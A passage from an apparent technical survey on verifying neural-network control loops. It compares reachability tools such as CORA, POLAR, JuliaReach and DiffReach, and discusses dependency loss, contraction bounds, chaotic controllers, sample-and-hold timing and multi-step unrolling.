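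ReachNN was slow even on two-variable problems. For one ReLU controller it took 3,184 seconds, while Sherlock, a tool that fits piecewise polynomials to ReLU networks, took 41. But ReachNN succeeded in some cases where faster tools failed. With a sigmoid controller on the same plant, it finished its proof in 779 seconds, while Verisig, which turns the network into extra differential equations for the plant, failed after 22 steps because its bounds grew too large.

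POLAR, a 2022 tool from the same five researchers, applies Bernstein polynomials to individual neurons instead. A neuron has only one input, so the grid no longer grows exponentially with the number of state variables. On one sigmoid benchmark, the published times are 23 seconds for POLAR and 69 seconds for ReachNN*, a successor to ReachNN.

### Sharing variables between state and control input

*Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) uses polynomial zonotopes to represent sets in both the network and the plant. The method is part of CORA. A polynomial zonotope has two kinds of factors. Dependent factors, written α, can appear in several terms and in products such as α₁³α₂. Independent factors, written β, each multiply a single vector.

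In the opening example, the state starts as x = α and the network's output is u = −0.5α + 0.05β. Both expressions contain the same α, so x + u = 0.5α + 0.05β. Combining the two sets in the usual way would lose this link, because it gives u its own copy of α and allows every pairing of x and u. Kochdumper and colleagues therefore combine the sets with a version of the operation that keeps the common factors.

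A verification tool can approximate each neuron in the network by a quadratic and add an interval for the error. For a ReLU with input z between −r and r, one such quadratic is (z + r)²/(4r), which lies at most r/4 above the ReLU. Two parallel lines around the same ReLU are r/2 apart, so the quadratic halves the error interval. But squaring an expression with p terms produces about p²/2 new ones, and this happens in every layer. The tool has to merge terms or switch to linear approximations in later layers. Merging replaces the old terms with new independent factors, which removes any link those terms carried between the controller's output and the plant's state.

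Independent factors also help limit the error that builds up over several steps. After one step in the example, x = 0.5α + 0.05β. The controller responds to the whole state, including the error term, and outputs −0.25α − 0.025β plus a new error of up to 0.05. When the tool adds x and u in a polynomial zonotope, the old error shrinks to 0.025β, and the total error settles at 0.1 over repeated steps. A simple Taylor model stores the error as an interval without a symbol such as β, so the old error in u can't cancel part of the old error in x. Adding intervals of ±0.05 and ±0.025 gives ±0.075, so the old error grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step, just as the whole set did when the tool kept only ranges. After 10 steps the interval is ±5.7, although the polynomial part has shrunk to ±0.001.

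This agrees with what Kochdumper and colleagues report. They attribute the slowness of Verisig 2.0 and POLAR to rapid growth of Taylor model remainders, which the zonotope form of the error prevents. Their comparison covers ReLU controllers with these times in seconds:

| Problem | State variables | Polynomial zonotopes | JuliaReach | Sherlock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unicycle | 3 | 3 | 93 | 526 |
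| Cart on a spring (TORA) | 4 | 13 | 2,040 | 30 |
| Car following | 6 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Airplane | 12 | 7 | 29 | failed |

With a tanh controller, the car-following problem took 2 seconds with polynomial zonotopes, 312 with POLAR and 1,512 with Verisig 2.0. The times for the other tools come from earlier publications, so small differences mean little, but hardware is unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference. But polynomial zonotopes failed on one two-variable problem with a tanh controller, which POLAR finished in 3 seconds.

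### Where two representations meet

Using one representation throughout avoids conversions, but it does not guarantee tight or fast results. Verisig 2.0 uses Taylor models for both the network and the plant, and their remainders still grow. The original Verisig turns everything into differential equations, which removes the interface between network and plant, but each neuron adds a state variable, which makes the combined system very large. Many other tools join a plant analyser to a separate network verifier, so each part can use the method that suits it. The link between state and control input then depends on what passes between the two parts.

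JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network. A zonotope can keep only linear relations, and Kochdumper and colleagues write that JuliaReach loses dependencies when it converts between Taylor models and zonotopes. One of those colleagues, Christian Schilling, also helped develop the JuliaReach method.

CROWN-Reach combines Taylor models with CROWN, which normally takes a box as input. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (Shen and Chou, 2026) states that CROWN-Reach and POLAR typically pass only intervals between plant and network. This seems inconsistent with the description of POLAR by Kochdumper and colleagues, in which polynomials approximate the individual neurons. The effect also depends on whether the interval bounds the plant's state x or the controller's output u. Boxing x before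 running CROWN loosens the bounds, but the resulting linear formula can still link u to x, whereas passing on only the range of u removes the link.

Shen and Chou's tool, DiffReach, makes the two representations match. A linear Taylor model has the form c + Az plus an interval, where z stands for the variables that describe the set. This is the same as an upper and a lower linear bound with equal slopes, so DiffReach requires CROWN to use the same slope for both bounds, which makes the network's output a linear Taylor model too. CROWN also needs a box as its input set, so DiffReach treats the map from z to the state as an extra first layer of the network. CROWN then works on the box of z values, and both x and u are expressed as functions of the same z.

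Some relations are still lost at this interface. DiffReach feeds the remainder of the state's Taylor model into the network as a separate input r and replaces the network's response to r with an interval. This cuts the same link as in the example above, where the old error grew by half at each step. DiffReach limits the resulting error by rewriting the state in new variables at each integration step, although any new enclosure can bring back some wrapping. It also turns nonlinear terms into intervals before they reach the network, which Shen and Chou expect to add little error when the time steps are short.

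These restrictions keep the computation small. The representation needs memory proportional to n² for n state variables, and its fixed size suits graphics processors. A test with six coupled quadrotors and 72 state variables took 0.20 seconds for 100 steps, compared with 0.14 seconds for a single quadrotor. The computed sets were on average 1.37 times as wide in the position variables as the spread of 100,000 simulated runs.

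Shen and Chou also compared DiffReach with immrax, an interval tool from the group that developed the embedding systems, on the equations of a quadrotor. The two tools took about the same time, but up to 95% of the immrax runs ended with sets of infinite volume. This comparison shows the value of keeping linear relations inside the plant, but it does not test the interface with a network.

For a quadrotor with a neural controller, the median volume of DiffReach's sets was 1.9 times that of the sampled states over the standard horizon and 18.6 times over a horizon five times as long. Those medians exclude the 42% of runs in which the computed set became infinite.

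## Real divergence of trajectories versus error added by the analysis

A computed set can grow because the loop really drives trajectories apart or because the method adds states that no trajectory reaches. A recursion for the width w(t) of the computed set separates the two causes:

w(t+1) ≤ (L + κ)w(t) + δ

L is the largest factor by which one pass around the loop can stretch the distance between two states. κ is slack proportional to the size of the set, and δ is slack of a fixed size. Wrapping, dependency loss and the gap above an unstable ReLU all roughly double when the set doubles in size, so they belong in κ. Rounding error and fixed error tolerances belong in δ.

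Suppose first that δ = 0 and the width takes the largest value the recursion allows at each step. With L = 0.9 and κ = 0.05, each step multiplies the width by 0.95, and after 50 steps the bounds have shrunk to 8% of their original width. If κ is 0.2 instead, the factor is 1.1 and the bounds become 117 times as wide in 50 steps, although the distance between the real trajectories has shrunk to at most 0.5% of its original value. The bounds shrink only if κ is smaller than 1 − L.

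An exact analysis of a loop whose trajectories separate by a factor of 1.1 per step also gives 117-fold growth. The two sets of bounds look the same on a plot, but the earlier set is about 23,000 times too wide, while this one is correct.

Fixed slack changes the picture less if the loop contracts. Writing a for L + κ, the worst-case width after t steps is

w(t) = aᵗw(0) + δ(aᵗ − 1)/(a − 1)

If a = L + κ is below 1, the width approaches δ/(1 − a). With δ = 0.01 and a = 0.95, this limit is 0.2, or 20 times the slack added in one step. If a = 1, the slack adds up to 0.5 over 50 steps. If a = 1.1, it compounds to 11.6 over the same 50 steps, and about three fifths of that comes from slack added in the first ten.

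κ is rarely constant. The gap between linear bounds on a smooth function grows with the square of the set's width, so κ grows with the width too. Suppose L = 0.9 and κ equals the current width. A set of width 0.09 then shrinks towards zero, while a set of width 0.11 grows slowly at first and passes 1,000 by step 30. This is one reason bounds can look stable for many steps and then suddenly become useless.

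### Lipschitz constants, logarithmic norms and contraction

L is a Lipschitz constant of the loop F, meaning ‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all states x and y in the region of interest. A loop with L below 1 is contracting. If it contracts everywhere and its equations do not change over time, all its trajectories converge to a single equilibrium, as *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) notes.

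The Lipschitz constant L depends on how one measures distance. A 45-degree rotation has L = 1 in Euclidean distance. In the max norm, where distance is the largest difference in any one variable, it has L = √2, the same factor by which axis-aligned boxes grow. A Lipschitz constant in the max norm can therefore include wrapping, in which case it overstates the real divergence.

For plants that change continuously, the counterpart of L is the logarithmic norm, which Germund Dahlquist and Sergei Lozinskii introduced independently in 1958. Kapela and Zgliczynski (2007), in *A Lohner-type algorithm for control systems and ordinary differential inclusions*, give the definition for a matrix A:

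μ(A) = limit of (‖I + hA‖ − 1)/h as h shrinks to 0 from above

Here A is the Jacobian of the closed loop, and μ(A), its logarithmic norm, is the fastest rate at which a small difference between two states can grow at that moment. If μ(A) stays below m, distances between states grow no faster than eᵐᵗ. *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning* (2024) treats m < 0 as the parallel of the discrete condition L < 1. An ordinary matrix norm can't show contraction here because it is never negative. If x changes at the rate −0.5x, the norm is 0.5, which gives a bound that allows growth, while the logarithmic norm is −0.5.

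In the max norm, μ is the largest row sum of A, taking the diagonal entry with its sign and the other entries as absolute values. For a plant that rotates at one radian per unit of time, μ is 1 in the max norm and 0 in the Euclidean norm. Over a full turn, the max-norm bound therefore allows growth by a factor of e^{2π} ≈ 535, the same growth derived above for boxes that a tool recomputes in ever smaller steps.

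Logarithmic norms also give reachable sets directly. *A Linear Differential Inclusion for Contraction Analysis to Known Trajectories* (2024) describes the usual procedure, which is to simulate one trajectory, bound the logarithmic norm in a region around it, and expand or shrink a ball around the trajectory at the rate given by that bound.

### An accuracy theorem for interval bounds

Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, prove a continuous-time version of the width recursion for embedding systems, which track the lower and upper limits of a box. Let e(t) be the largest difference, in any variable, between a real trajectory and the limits of the computed box. Then

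e(t) ≤ eᶜᵗe(0) + (ℓᵤE + ℓ_wD)(eᶜᵗ − 1)/c

- c is the largest logarithmic norm of the embedding system in the region.
- E is the largest gap between the network's output at a single state and the verifier's bounds there.
- D is the largest gap between the actual disturbance and the limits of its range.
- ℓᵤ and ℓ_w limit how strongly the embedding system responds to changes in the control input and the disturbance.

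The error comes from the initial width, the network bounds and the disturbances, and c sets the rate at which all three contributions grow. If c is negative, the effect of the initial width fades and the other two contributions together stay below (ℓᵤE + ℓ_wD)/|c|. The paper uses this result to choose where and when to split a set.

However, c describes the boxes rather than the real trajectories, so it combines the effects of L and κ. In the earlier example with u = −x₁ − x₂, the true rate of change of x₁ is −x₁, which gives a row total of −1. The hybrid version's bound on that rate is −r₁ + 2r₂, which gives a row total of 1, so the theorem allows exponential growth.

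The paper also gives a simpler upper limit on c, which equals the open-loop rate plus ℓᵤ times the Lipschitz constant of the network bounds. This limit is looser still, because the Lipschitz constant is the same whether feedback pushes the state inward or outward. If x changes at the rate u and u = −0.5x, the limit is 0.5, even though the loop contracts at a rate of 0.5. The theorem also assumes that the controller acts continuously, but the controllers in the experiments hold their output between updates.

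Proving that a loop contracts requires a bound on the logarithmic norm over a whole region, and dependency loss can make this bound too loose as well. In *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, Davydov (2025) divides the region into boxes, bounds the matrix entries on each box, and checks one eigenvalue per box. He demonstrates the method on an inverted pendulum.

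Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, show that whether interval arithmetic can prove contraction can depend on how the condition is written. In their one-variable example, contraction requires an expression to be at most 0. Interval arithmetic gives [−5.75, 1.5] for the standard form and [−5, 0] for an algebraically equal one, so only the second proves contraction. With the better form, they trained a controller for a quadrotor with 10 state variables and verified a contraction region in under 10 minutes. The guarantee applies only while trajectories stay inside that region, and the check does not prove that they do.

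### Comparing the bounds with simulated trajectories

To distinguish real divergence from error added by the analysis, researchers divide the size of the over-approximated reachable set by the spread of simulated trajectories. If both grow but the ratio stays steady, the trajectories are diverging, whereas a rising ratio means that error from the analysis is compounding.

Sidrane and Tumova analysed the same loop, a car controlled by a network with 100 hidden neurons, in two ways. With concrete steps, the computed boxes had 37.7 times the volume of the boxes around the simulated states. When the tool instead computed several steps in one calculation, the ratio was 3.89. The real divergence was the same in both analyses, so this difference comes entirely from the method. The ratios of the widths were smaller, 1.88 and 1.28, because volume multiplies the excess across all the state variables.

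The ratio is an estimate, since the true set is unknown. Simulated states all lie inside the true set, so their spread is usually too small and the ratio too large. Suppose a variable reaches its maximum when the trajectory starts from one corner of a six-dimensional box. The chance that a random starting state is within 5% of the box's width from that corner in every variable is 0.05⁶, so a million samples will probably include none. In two dimensions, about 2,500 of the million would be that close.

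Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*, quantify this uncertainty. They take the convex hull of M simulated end states, which is the smallest convex set containing them. Under certain conditions, including that the reachable set's boundary comes from the starting set's boundary, this hull is within ε of the true set's hull with probability at least

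1 − K(1 − p)ᴹ

K is the number of balls of radius ε/(2L) needed to cover the boundary of the starting set, and p is the smallest chance that a sample lands within that distance of any given boundary point. L covers the whole horizon, so 50 steps that each stretch distances by a factor of 1.1 can give L = 117. The radius must then be 117 times smaller than for L = 1, which requires many more samples. The comparison is therefore least reliable for loops whose trajectories really diverge. For a loop with two state variables and L = 1, 1,400 samples on the boundary were enough to guarantee an ε of 0.02 with probability 99.99%.

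A rigorous alternative is to compute an inner approximation, which contains only reachable states, so that the true width lies between two proven limits. Goubault and Putot's *RINO* does this for smooth networks. In a benchmark where a car must climb out of a valley, the range of positions after 75 steps was between 0.095 and 0.188 wide, so the outer bound was at most about twice the true width. For several variables in other benchmarks, the inner approximation was empty and gave no useful lower limit.

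### Chaotic loops

A Lyapunov exponent λ measures how fast trajectories really separate in the long run. For two trajectories that start a tiny distance d(0) apart,

λ = long-run average of (1/t) ln(d(t)/d(0))

The logarithmic norm is an upper bound on the separation rate at each moment, so a positive value may only reflect a poor choice of norm. A positive Lyapunov exponent means that nearby trajectories separate exponentially. If λ = 0.5 per second, a set of width 0.01 reaches width 1 in ln(100)/0.5, or about 9.2 seconds. Making the starting set ten times smaller delays this by only 4.6 seconds. No sound method can avoid this growth, even by splitting the starting set, because its bounds must together contain all the real trajectories.

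Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured exponents for learned controllers on seven simulated tasks. For each task, they trained three controllers with each of three reinforcement learning algorithms (SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3). For each controller, they followed perturbations of size 10⁻⁴ from 20 starting states over 1,000 steps, rescaling them every 10 steps to keep them small.

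With no control input, the largest exponent was zero on every task. SAC and TD3 gave negative exponents on the three tasks with four state variables, while Dreamer V3 gave small positive ones. All three algorithms gave positive exponents on the four tasks with 18 state variables. Young and Pugeault conclude that the controllers directly influence stability. That seems right, but a walking robot without commands presumably falls over, so the controlled and uncontrolled runs also involve very different motions.

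They then retrained Dreamer V3 with a penalty on the spread between several predicted futures from the same state. The average largest exponents were:

| Task | State variables | Dreamer V3 | With penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pointmass | 4 | 0.0326 | −0.0275 |
| Cartpole Balance | 4 | 0.0249 | 0.0231 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 4 | 0.0149 | 0.0235 |
| Walker Stand | 18 | 0.1688 | 0.0654 |
| Walker Walk | 18 | 0.1614 | 0.1405 |
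| Walker Run | 18 | 0.1345 | 0.1106 |
| Cheetah Run | 18 | 0.0337 | 0.0283 |

If these exponents are rates per simulation step, a difference of 10⁻⁴ in Walker Walk grows to 1 in about 57 steps. This roughly fits a demonstration with a SAC controller on the same task, where changing the torso's starting angle by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different motion after 50 steps. For Walker Stand, the penalty extends the time for the same growth from about 55 steps to 141 and lowers the reward by about 1%. Training can therefore reduce real divergence, which a better verifier cannot do, but six of the seven exponents remained positive.

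Young and Pugeault argue that safe behaviour cannot be guaranteed when a loop is chaotic. One objection is that safety often does not require predicting the exact state. In the chaotic loops they studied, the Lyapunov exponents summed to a negative number, so small volumes of states shrink even as they stretch in some directions, and trajectories can stay within a bounded region. Dreamer V3 scored 979 out of 1,000 on Cartpole Balance despite its positive exponent, because the system kept circling within a region of high reward.

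A chaotic system can even be easy to prove safe. The rule x(t+1) = 4x(t)(1 − x(t)) is chaotic, and an interval one millionth wide typically spreads over the whole range from 0 to 1 in about 20 steps. But the right-hand side equals 1 − (2x(t) − 1)², and interval arithmetic on this form maps [0, 1] exactly to [0, 1]. This one calculation proves that [0, 1] is an invariant set, meaning that a state that starts there never leaves.

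The objection works only if the whole region in which the trajectories wander is safe. It does not help with a specification that requires the state to be in a small goal set at a given time. It is also weaker for the 18-variable tasks, where the rewards were chaotic too and a tiny change in the starting state could greatly reduce the total reward. Negative sums along simulated runs also do not prove that every trajectory stays within bounds.

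## Continuous motion between control updates

A physical plant moves continuously, but a digital controller acts only at fixed times. As Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems*, point out, a network needs some time to compute each output. The controller therefore reads the state at sampling times t₀, t₁, t₂ and so on, and keeps its output constant in between. This arrangement is called sample-and-hold. From tₖ until the next sampling time, the state changes at the rate

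f(x(t), N(x(tₖ)))

where f now gives the plant's rate of change instead of its next state. The state x(t) keeps moving while the network's input stays fixed at the last reading. Xiang and colleagues define safety over the whole time interval, so the loop is safe only if no trajectory enters the unsafe set at any moment, including between samples.

### A violation that the samples miss

A double integrator has position p and velocity v, and its controller computes u = −2v once per second. It starts at p = 0 with v = 1, so the controller holds u = −2 for the first second. After τ seconds the position is τ − τ², which peaks at 0.25 halfway through the second and is back at 0 when the controller next reads the state. The velocity is then −1, so the controller outputs 2, and over the next second the position falls to −0.25 and returns to 0.

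The position is 0 at every sampling time. If positions above 0.2 are unsafe, a check only at the sampling times passes for any horizon, even though the position exceeds 0.2 every two seconds.

While this plant's acceleration is constant at u, its position differs from the straight line between its two sampled values by at most |u|h²/8, where h is the control period. This bound is 0.25 here and would be 0.0025 if the controller updated every 0.1 seconds. A tool could enlarge the unsafe set by this margin. Most plants have no such formula, so tools instead compute a set that contains every state the plant can reach between updates.

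### Enclosing the whole interval

Kochdumper and colleagues give the procedure that CORA follows in each control period:

1. Bound the network's output over the computed set at the sampling time.
2. Add the control input to the state as extra variables whose rate of change is zero.
3. Enclose the motion of this larger system, both at the end of the period and over the whole period.
4. Drop the extra variables and pass the end set on to the next period.

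The whole-period sets form a flowpipe, which contains every trajectory at every moment. The tool checks the flowpipe against the unsafe set but starts the next period from the end set, which is usually much smaller. In the example above, the whole-period set covers positions from 0 to 0.25, while the end set is a single state. The distinction also matters when checking whether the car in the unicycle benchmark reaches its goal, which it does only at the last moment. According to Sasaki and colleagues, JuliaReach gets a more precise result there by evaluating its set at exactly 10 seconds instead of over the last time interval.

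Enclosing the motion is the difficult step, because nonlinear equations rarely have an exact solution formula. Shen and Chou describe the usual method for Taylor models. Any solution satisfies

x(τ) = x(0) + ∫ f(x(s)) ds, integrated from 0 to τ

Picard iteration repeatedly substitutes a rough polynomial for x on the right-hand side to get a better one on the left. The tool then picks a trial interval for the remaining error and applies the integral to the polynomial plus this interval. If the resulting error interval fits inside the trial interval, the true solution must lie within the enclosure. Otherwise, the tool enlarges the trial interval and repeats the check.

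In a simple example, the controller holds its output at 0 for 0.1 seconds, and x starts at 1 and changes at the rate −x. One iteration gives the polynomial 1 − τ. We guess that its error lies in [−0.001, 0.006]. Integrating with this guess included gives 1 − τ plus an error of τ²/2 − τ·[−0.001, 0.006], which lies in [−0.0006, 0.0051] for all τ from 0 to 0.1. This interval fits inside the guess, so the enclosure holds throughout the period. The true error at the end is 0.0048.

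A tool can divide a control period into several shorter integration steps. This makes each remainder smaller but produces more of them to carry forward.

### Forward Euler leaves this error out

Forward Euler replaces the enclosure with the formula x + f(x)h. In the double integrator example, it puts the position at 1 after the first second, although the true position is 0 and never exceeded 0.25. This error causes a false alarm here, but on other plants it can hide a violation.

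The error of one step is at most h²M/2, where M bounds the second derivative of the state during the step. With h = 1 and M = 2, the bound is 1, which equals the error in the example. The bound also holds throughout the step if the tool draws a straight line from the old state to the Euler state. An analysis that adds this amount at every step is therefore valid for the continuous plant.

*Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) uses forward Euler because network verifiers work in discrete time. It bounds the one-step Euler error and the error of its learned plant models, then tightens the proof conditions by both amounts so that the conclusions hold for the real continuous system.

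The discrete-time versions of the ARCH-COMP problems use plain forward Euler, with no allowance for motion within a step. Akinwande and colleagues test their branch-and-bound tool CLIPPER on these versions. To run CROWN-Reach on the same equations, they removed its Picard enclosure and the matching remainder, which only account for motion within a step. This makes the comparison between tools fair, but they warn that continuous-time results do not automatically carry over to discrete time, because the closed loop behaves differently.

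### How the model of time changes the answer

A further option is to assume continuous feedback, in which the network's output follows the state at every instant. The immrax tool currently supports only this model, so its ARCH-COMP results describe a different loop from those of the other three tools. On three problems, the answer depends on the choice:

| Problem | Sample-and-hold (CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach) | Continuous feedback (immrax) | Forward Euler (Akinwande and colleagues) |
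| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single pendulum | verified | violated | false |
| TORA, sigmoid controller | verified | verified | false |
| TORA, tanh controller | verified | verified | false |

Akinwande and colleagues base their "false" labels on simulated runs of the Euler model. For TORA, the cart on a spring, a short calculation confirms the labels. The cart's position x₁ changes at the rate x₂, and its speed x₂ changes at the rate −x₁ + 0.1 sin x₃, where x₃ is the angle of a rotating arm. The controller can affect the cart only through the arm, which contributes at most 0.1 to the cart's acceleration. Without the arm, the point (x₁, x₂) would circle the origin at a constant distance.

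An Euler step of 0.5 seconds multiplies that distance by √1.25, or about 1.12, and ten steps roughly triple it. The arm can change the distance by at most 0.05 per step. The cart starts at least 0.86 from the origin, so after the full 5 seconds the Euler cart is at least 1.7 away, whatever the controller does. Every state in the goal set is within 0.93 of the origin. From the second step onward, the Euler cart is too far from the origin to be in the goal set, and at the first step its position is near −0.98, outside the goal's range of −0.1 to 0.2. No controller could pass this version of the test, so the failure is not evidence about the networks.

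The margin is smaller for the pendulum. It starts at an angle between 1 and 1.175, moving away from upright at a speed of up to 0.2. The angle must stay between 0 and 1 from 0.5 seconds to 1 second. The controller updates every 0.05 seconds. In immrax's simulation from the largest starting angle and speed, the angle has not fallen below 1 by 0.5 seconds.

A rough estimate shows that a small difference in the computed motion can change the result. From that corner, a constant acceleration of −2.2 brings the angle to exactly 1 after 0.5 seconds. Ten Euler steps with the same acceleration end at 1.0275, because each step moves the angle at the speed from the start of the step. A controller that only just meets the deadline can therefore miss it under Euler. Continuous feedback probably fails because it pushes less hard than a held command, which is based on a slightly old reading, taken when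 the pendulum was further from upright and returning more slowly.

Sample-and-hold is the closest of the three to a digital controller, so its result should be relevant to real hardware. It is still an idealisation, because it applies each output at the moment of the reading, even though outputs are held because computing them takes time. It also assumes perfectly regular updates, while real update times vary slightly. These details could matter for a loop with as small a margin as the pendulum seems to have.

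### Why faster controllers are harder to verify

More frequent updates usually improve control, but they also require a verifier to analyse more passes through the control loop over the same time horizon. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, measured the effect on an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second while a network steers it from camera images. A second network replaces the camera and generates small images from the aircraft's sideways position and heading.

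They divide the state space into 128 × 128 cells and compute which cells the aircraft can reach from each cell in one control period. A cell counts as verified if no chain of these moves leads off the runway. The results were:

| Control frequency | 1 Hz | 2 Hz | 10 Hz | 100 Hz | Continuous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cells verified | 90% | 89% | 76% | 0% | 84% |

The likely cause of the collapse at 100 Hz is rounding, as the aircraft is still controllable at that rate. The method expands each computed set to whole cells after every period. At 100 Hz the aircraft moves at most 5 centimetres per period, while the cells are at least 15 centimetres wide. Even a slight sideways motion puts part of a cell's image into the next cell, and the analysis must then allow for an aircraft anywhere in that cell. In the analysis, the aircraft can therefore cross a whole cell each period, a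 speed of at least 15 metres per second, which is at least three times its real speed.

The continuous method avoids this by removing the control updates. For each cell, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues simulate some trajectories, draw an enlarged box around them, and fit a linear formula to the controller's response inside the box. They add a noise band to cover the difference between the formula and the network. Replacing the network with this formula makes the loop an ordinary continuous system, whose motion CORA can enclose over a time step. If the enclosure leaves the box, they enlarge the box and repeat. Rounding happens once per time step, however fast the controller is. The formula also keeps the link between steering and state, so timing may explain only part of the gain over the 100 Hz result.

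The 84% is not fully proved, because the noise band has to contain the network's real output everywhere in the box, and two verifiers, α,β-CROWN and nnenum, could neither prove nor refute this for about 80% of the cells. α,β-CROWN timed out on most of them even with a 12-hour limit. In a few other cells, the verifiers found outputs about 5% outside the band. Widening the band by 10% lowered the verified share only to 83%, which suggests the result is not very sensitive to small errors in the band. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues call this the first verification method for continuously acting networks, although the embedding systems that Jafarpour and colleagues published in 2023 also allow continuous feedback.

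Running the controller at a lower rate can also make verification easier. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) tested this on a car that must brake before it hits a stopped obstacle. The share of inconclusive cells fell from 38.7% at 20 Hz to 7.4% at 10 Hz and 3.5% at 5 Hz. Control got slightly worse, and the number of cells that simulation showed to be unsafe rose by 1.7% at 10 Hz and 4.4% at 5 Hz. That seems a good trade if the aim is a proof, but it requires changing the system itself to make it easier to verify.

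Errors of a fixed size per update, such as rounding to cells, add up faster as the control frequency rises. By contrast, if loose network bounds leave an acceleration command uncertain by e, holding it for a period h makes the speed uncertain by eh. Over one second these contributions add up to e at any frequency, before feedback shrinks or enlarges them.

CartPole, one of the unsolved ARCH-COMP problems, has frequent control updates and a demanding specification. A network balances a pole on a moving cart, updating its control output every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds. That is 500 control steps, ten times as many as in the car-following problem. The cart's position and the pole's angle start within 0.1 of zero. From 8 seconds onward, the position, the angle and the pole's angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero.

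The bounds on position and angle must therefore shrink a hundredfold in 400 steps, or about 1.1% per step on average. If the loop contracts only that fast, slack of 1.2% of the set's width per step stops the bounds from shrinking. With ten updates per second, the same contraction would take 80 steps at about 5.6% each, so the bounds could still shrink with much more slack per step.

None of the four tools verified CartPole from the full starting set. CORA succeeded in 227 seconds after its developers cut each radius of the set to 40%, which leaves under 3% of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the high control frequency makes the computed sets too loose. The tiny target and the naturally unstable pole probably also contribute. CartPole is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of control frequency than the taxiing and braking experiments, which varied the frequency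 on the same plant.

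## Analysing several time steps at once

Every concrete step ends by enclosing the state set in a simple shape, and the next step starts from that shape, excess included. A symbolic query skips the enclosures in between. It copies the equations of the controller and the plant once per step, links the copies, and bounds only the final state. For three steps, the tool looks for the largest and smallest value of each variable in x₃, subject to x₀ lying in X₀ and

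x₁ = f(x₀, N(x₀)), x₂ = f(x₁, N(x₁)), x₃ = f(x₂, N(x₂))

The intermediate states x₁ and x₂ stay in the calculation as unknowns. If the encoding is exact, they can only take values that belong to the same trajectory.

### What survives over two steps

The double integrator from the discussion of wrapping shows the difference. With its controller, the loop is

p(t+1) = 0.75p(t) + 0.5v(t), v(t+1) = −0.5p(t)

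As shown there, concrete steps never shrink the box with p between −2 and 2 and v between −1 and 1. The position can be 2 after one step only if the loop started at p = 2 and v = 1, and the new speed is then −1. The box loses this relation, so it also contains p = 2 with v = 1, from which the next position is again 2.

A two-step query keeps the relation because it writes both variables in terms of the starting state:

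p(2) = 0.3125p(0) + 0.375v(0), v(2) = −0.375p(0) − 0.25v(0)

Both now lie between −1 and 1. This box has an area of 4, compared with 8 for the concrete one. It is still larger than the true set, which has an area of 0.5, because the query encloses its final result in a box. Enclosing only once every two steps is enough to change the outcome here. If the tool keeps making two-step jumps, the boxes shrink by about a third per jump in the long run.

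### Exact copies and relaxed copies

The example has no unstable neurons, so substitution is exact. With unstable ReLUs, a tool can encode every copy of the network exactly as a mixed-integer program, so the network adds no slack over any number of steps. The tool can instead replace each unstable neuron with linear bounds, which preserves the relations between steps but adds slack for every copy.

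If that slack is the same size each time, the total levels off in a contracting loop and compounds in a diverging one, as in the width recursion above.

Many tools that analyse several time steps at once still run concrete steps first, because linear bounds on a neuron or a nonlinear plant are valid only over a known range of inputs. CLIPPER, the branch-and-bound tool of Akinwande and colleagues, gets these ranges from one concrete pass over the horizon. If the ranges from that pass are loose, the relaxations in the symbolic query are loose too. With an exact ReLU encoding, loose ranges for the neurons don't affect the answer, but they slow the solver down.

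Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022), in *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems*, prove that unrolling never loosens the bounds for a large class of network verifiers, including mixed-integer encodings, linear programs and backward linear bound propagation such as CROWN. They show that any solution of the unrolled problem also satisfies the constraints of the step-by-step problem, which additionally allows intermediate states that no single trajectory passes through.

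The theorem does not cover forward propagation, which pushes linear bounds from the input towards the output. Chen and colleagues give a counterexample, a network that imitates a two-variable oscillator. With forward propagation, the unrolled boxes were looser than the concrete ones after two steps.

Their experiments use a pole balanced on a cart, with four state variables. In one, a ReLU network with two layers of 100 neurons models the whole closed loop, and a linear program computes the bounds. The bounds from concrete steps were far too loose by step 8, while the unrolled bounds remained informative for 30 steps. Computing eight steps took 161.3 seconds unrolled and 3.1 seconds with concrete steps. In the other experiment, backward linear propagation was tighter when unrolled, but both versions became too loose after three steps. That model also had a disturbance of up to 0.05 in every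 variable at every step, so the weaker relaxation is probably not the only reason the bounds were loose.

### OVERT

The tool that established this approach for nonlinear plants is OVERT. Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *OVERT*, turn the plant's equations into a form that a mixed-integer solver can handle together with a ReLU network. They start by breaking each equation into functions of one variable. For example, sin(x² + y − log z) becomes

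v₁ = x², v₂ = log z, v₃ = v₁ + y − v₂, v₄ = sin v₃

A product xy becomes exp(log x + log y), after a shift that makes both factors positive.

OVERT then bounds each one-variable function above and below by connected straight pieces. Where the function curves upward, the upper bound uses chords between points on the curve and the lower bound uses tangents. Where it curves downward, the upper bound uses tangents and the lower bound uses chords. OVERT places the breakpoints to minimise the area between bound and function. For x² between 0 and 2, a single chord lies up to 1 above the curve, two chords up to 0.25, and four up to 0.0625. Sidrane and colleagues used enough pieces to keep the relative error below 2%.

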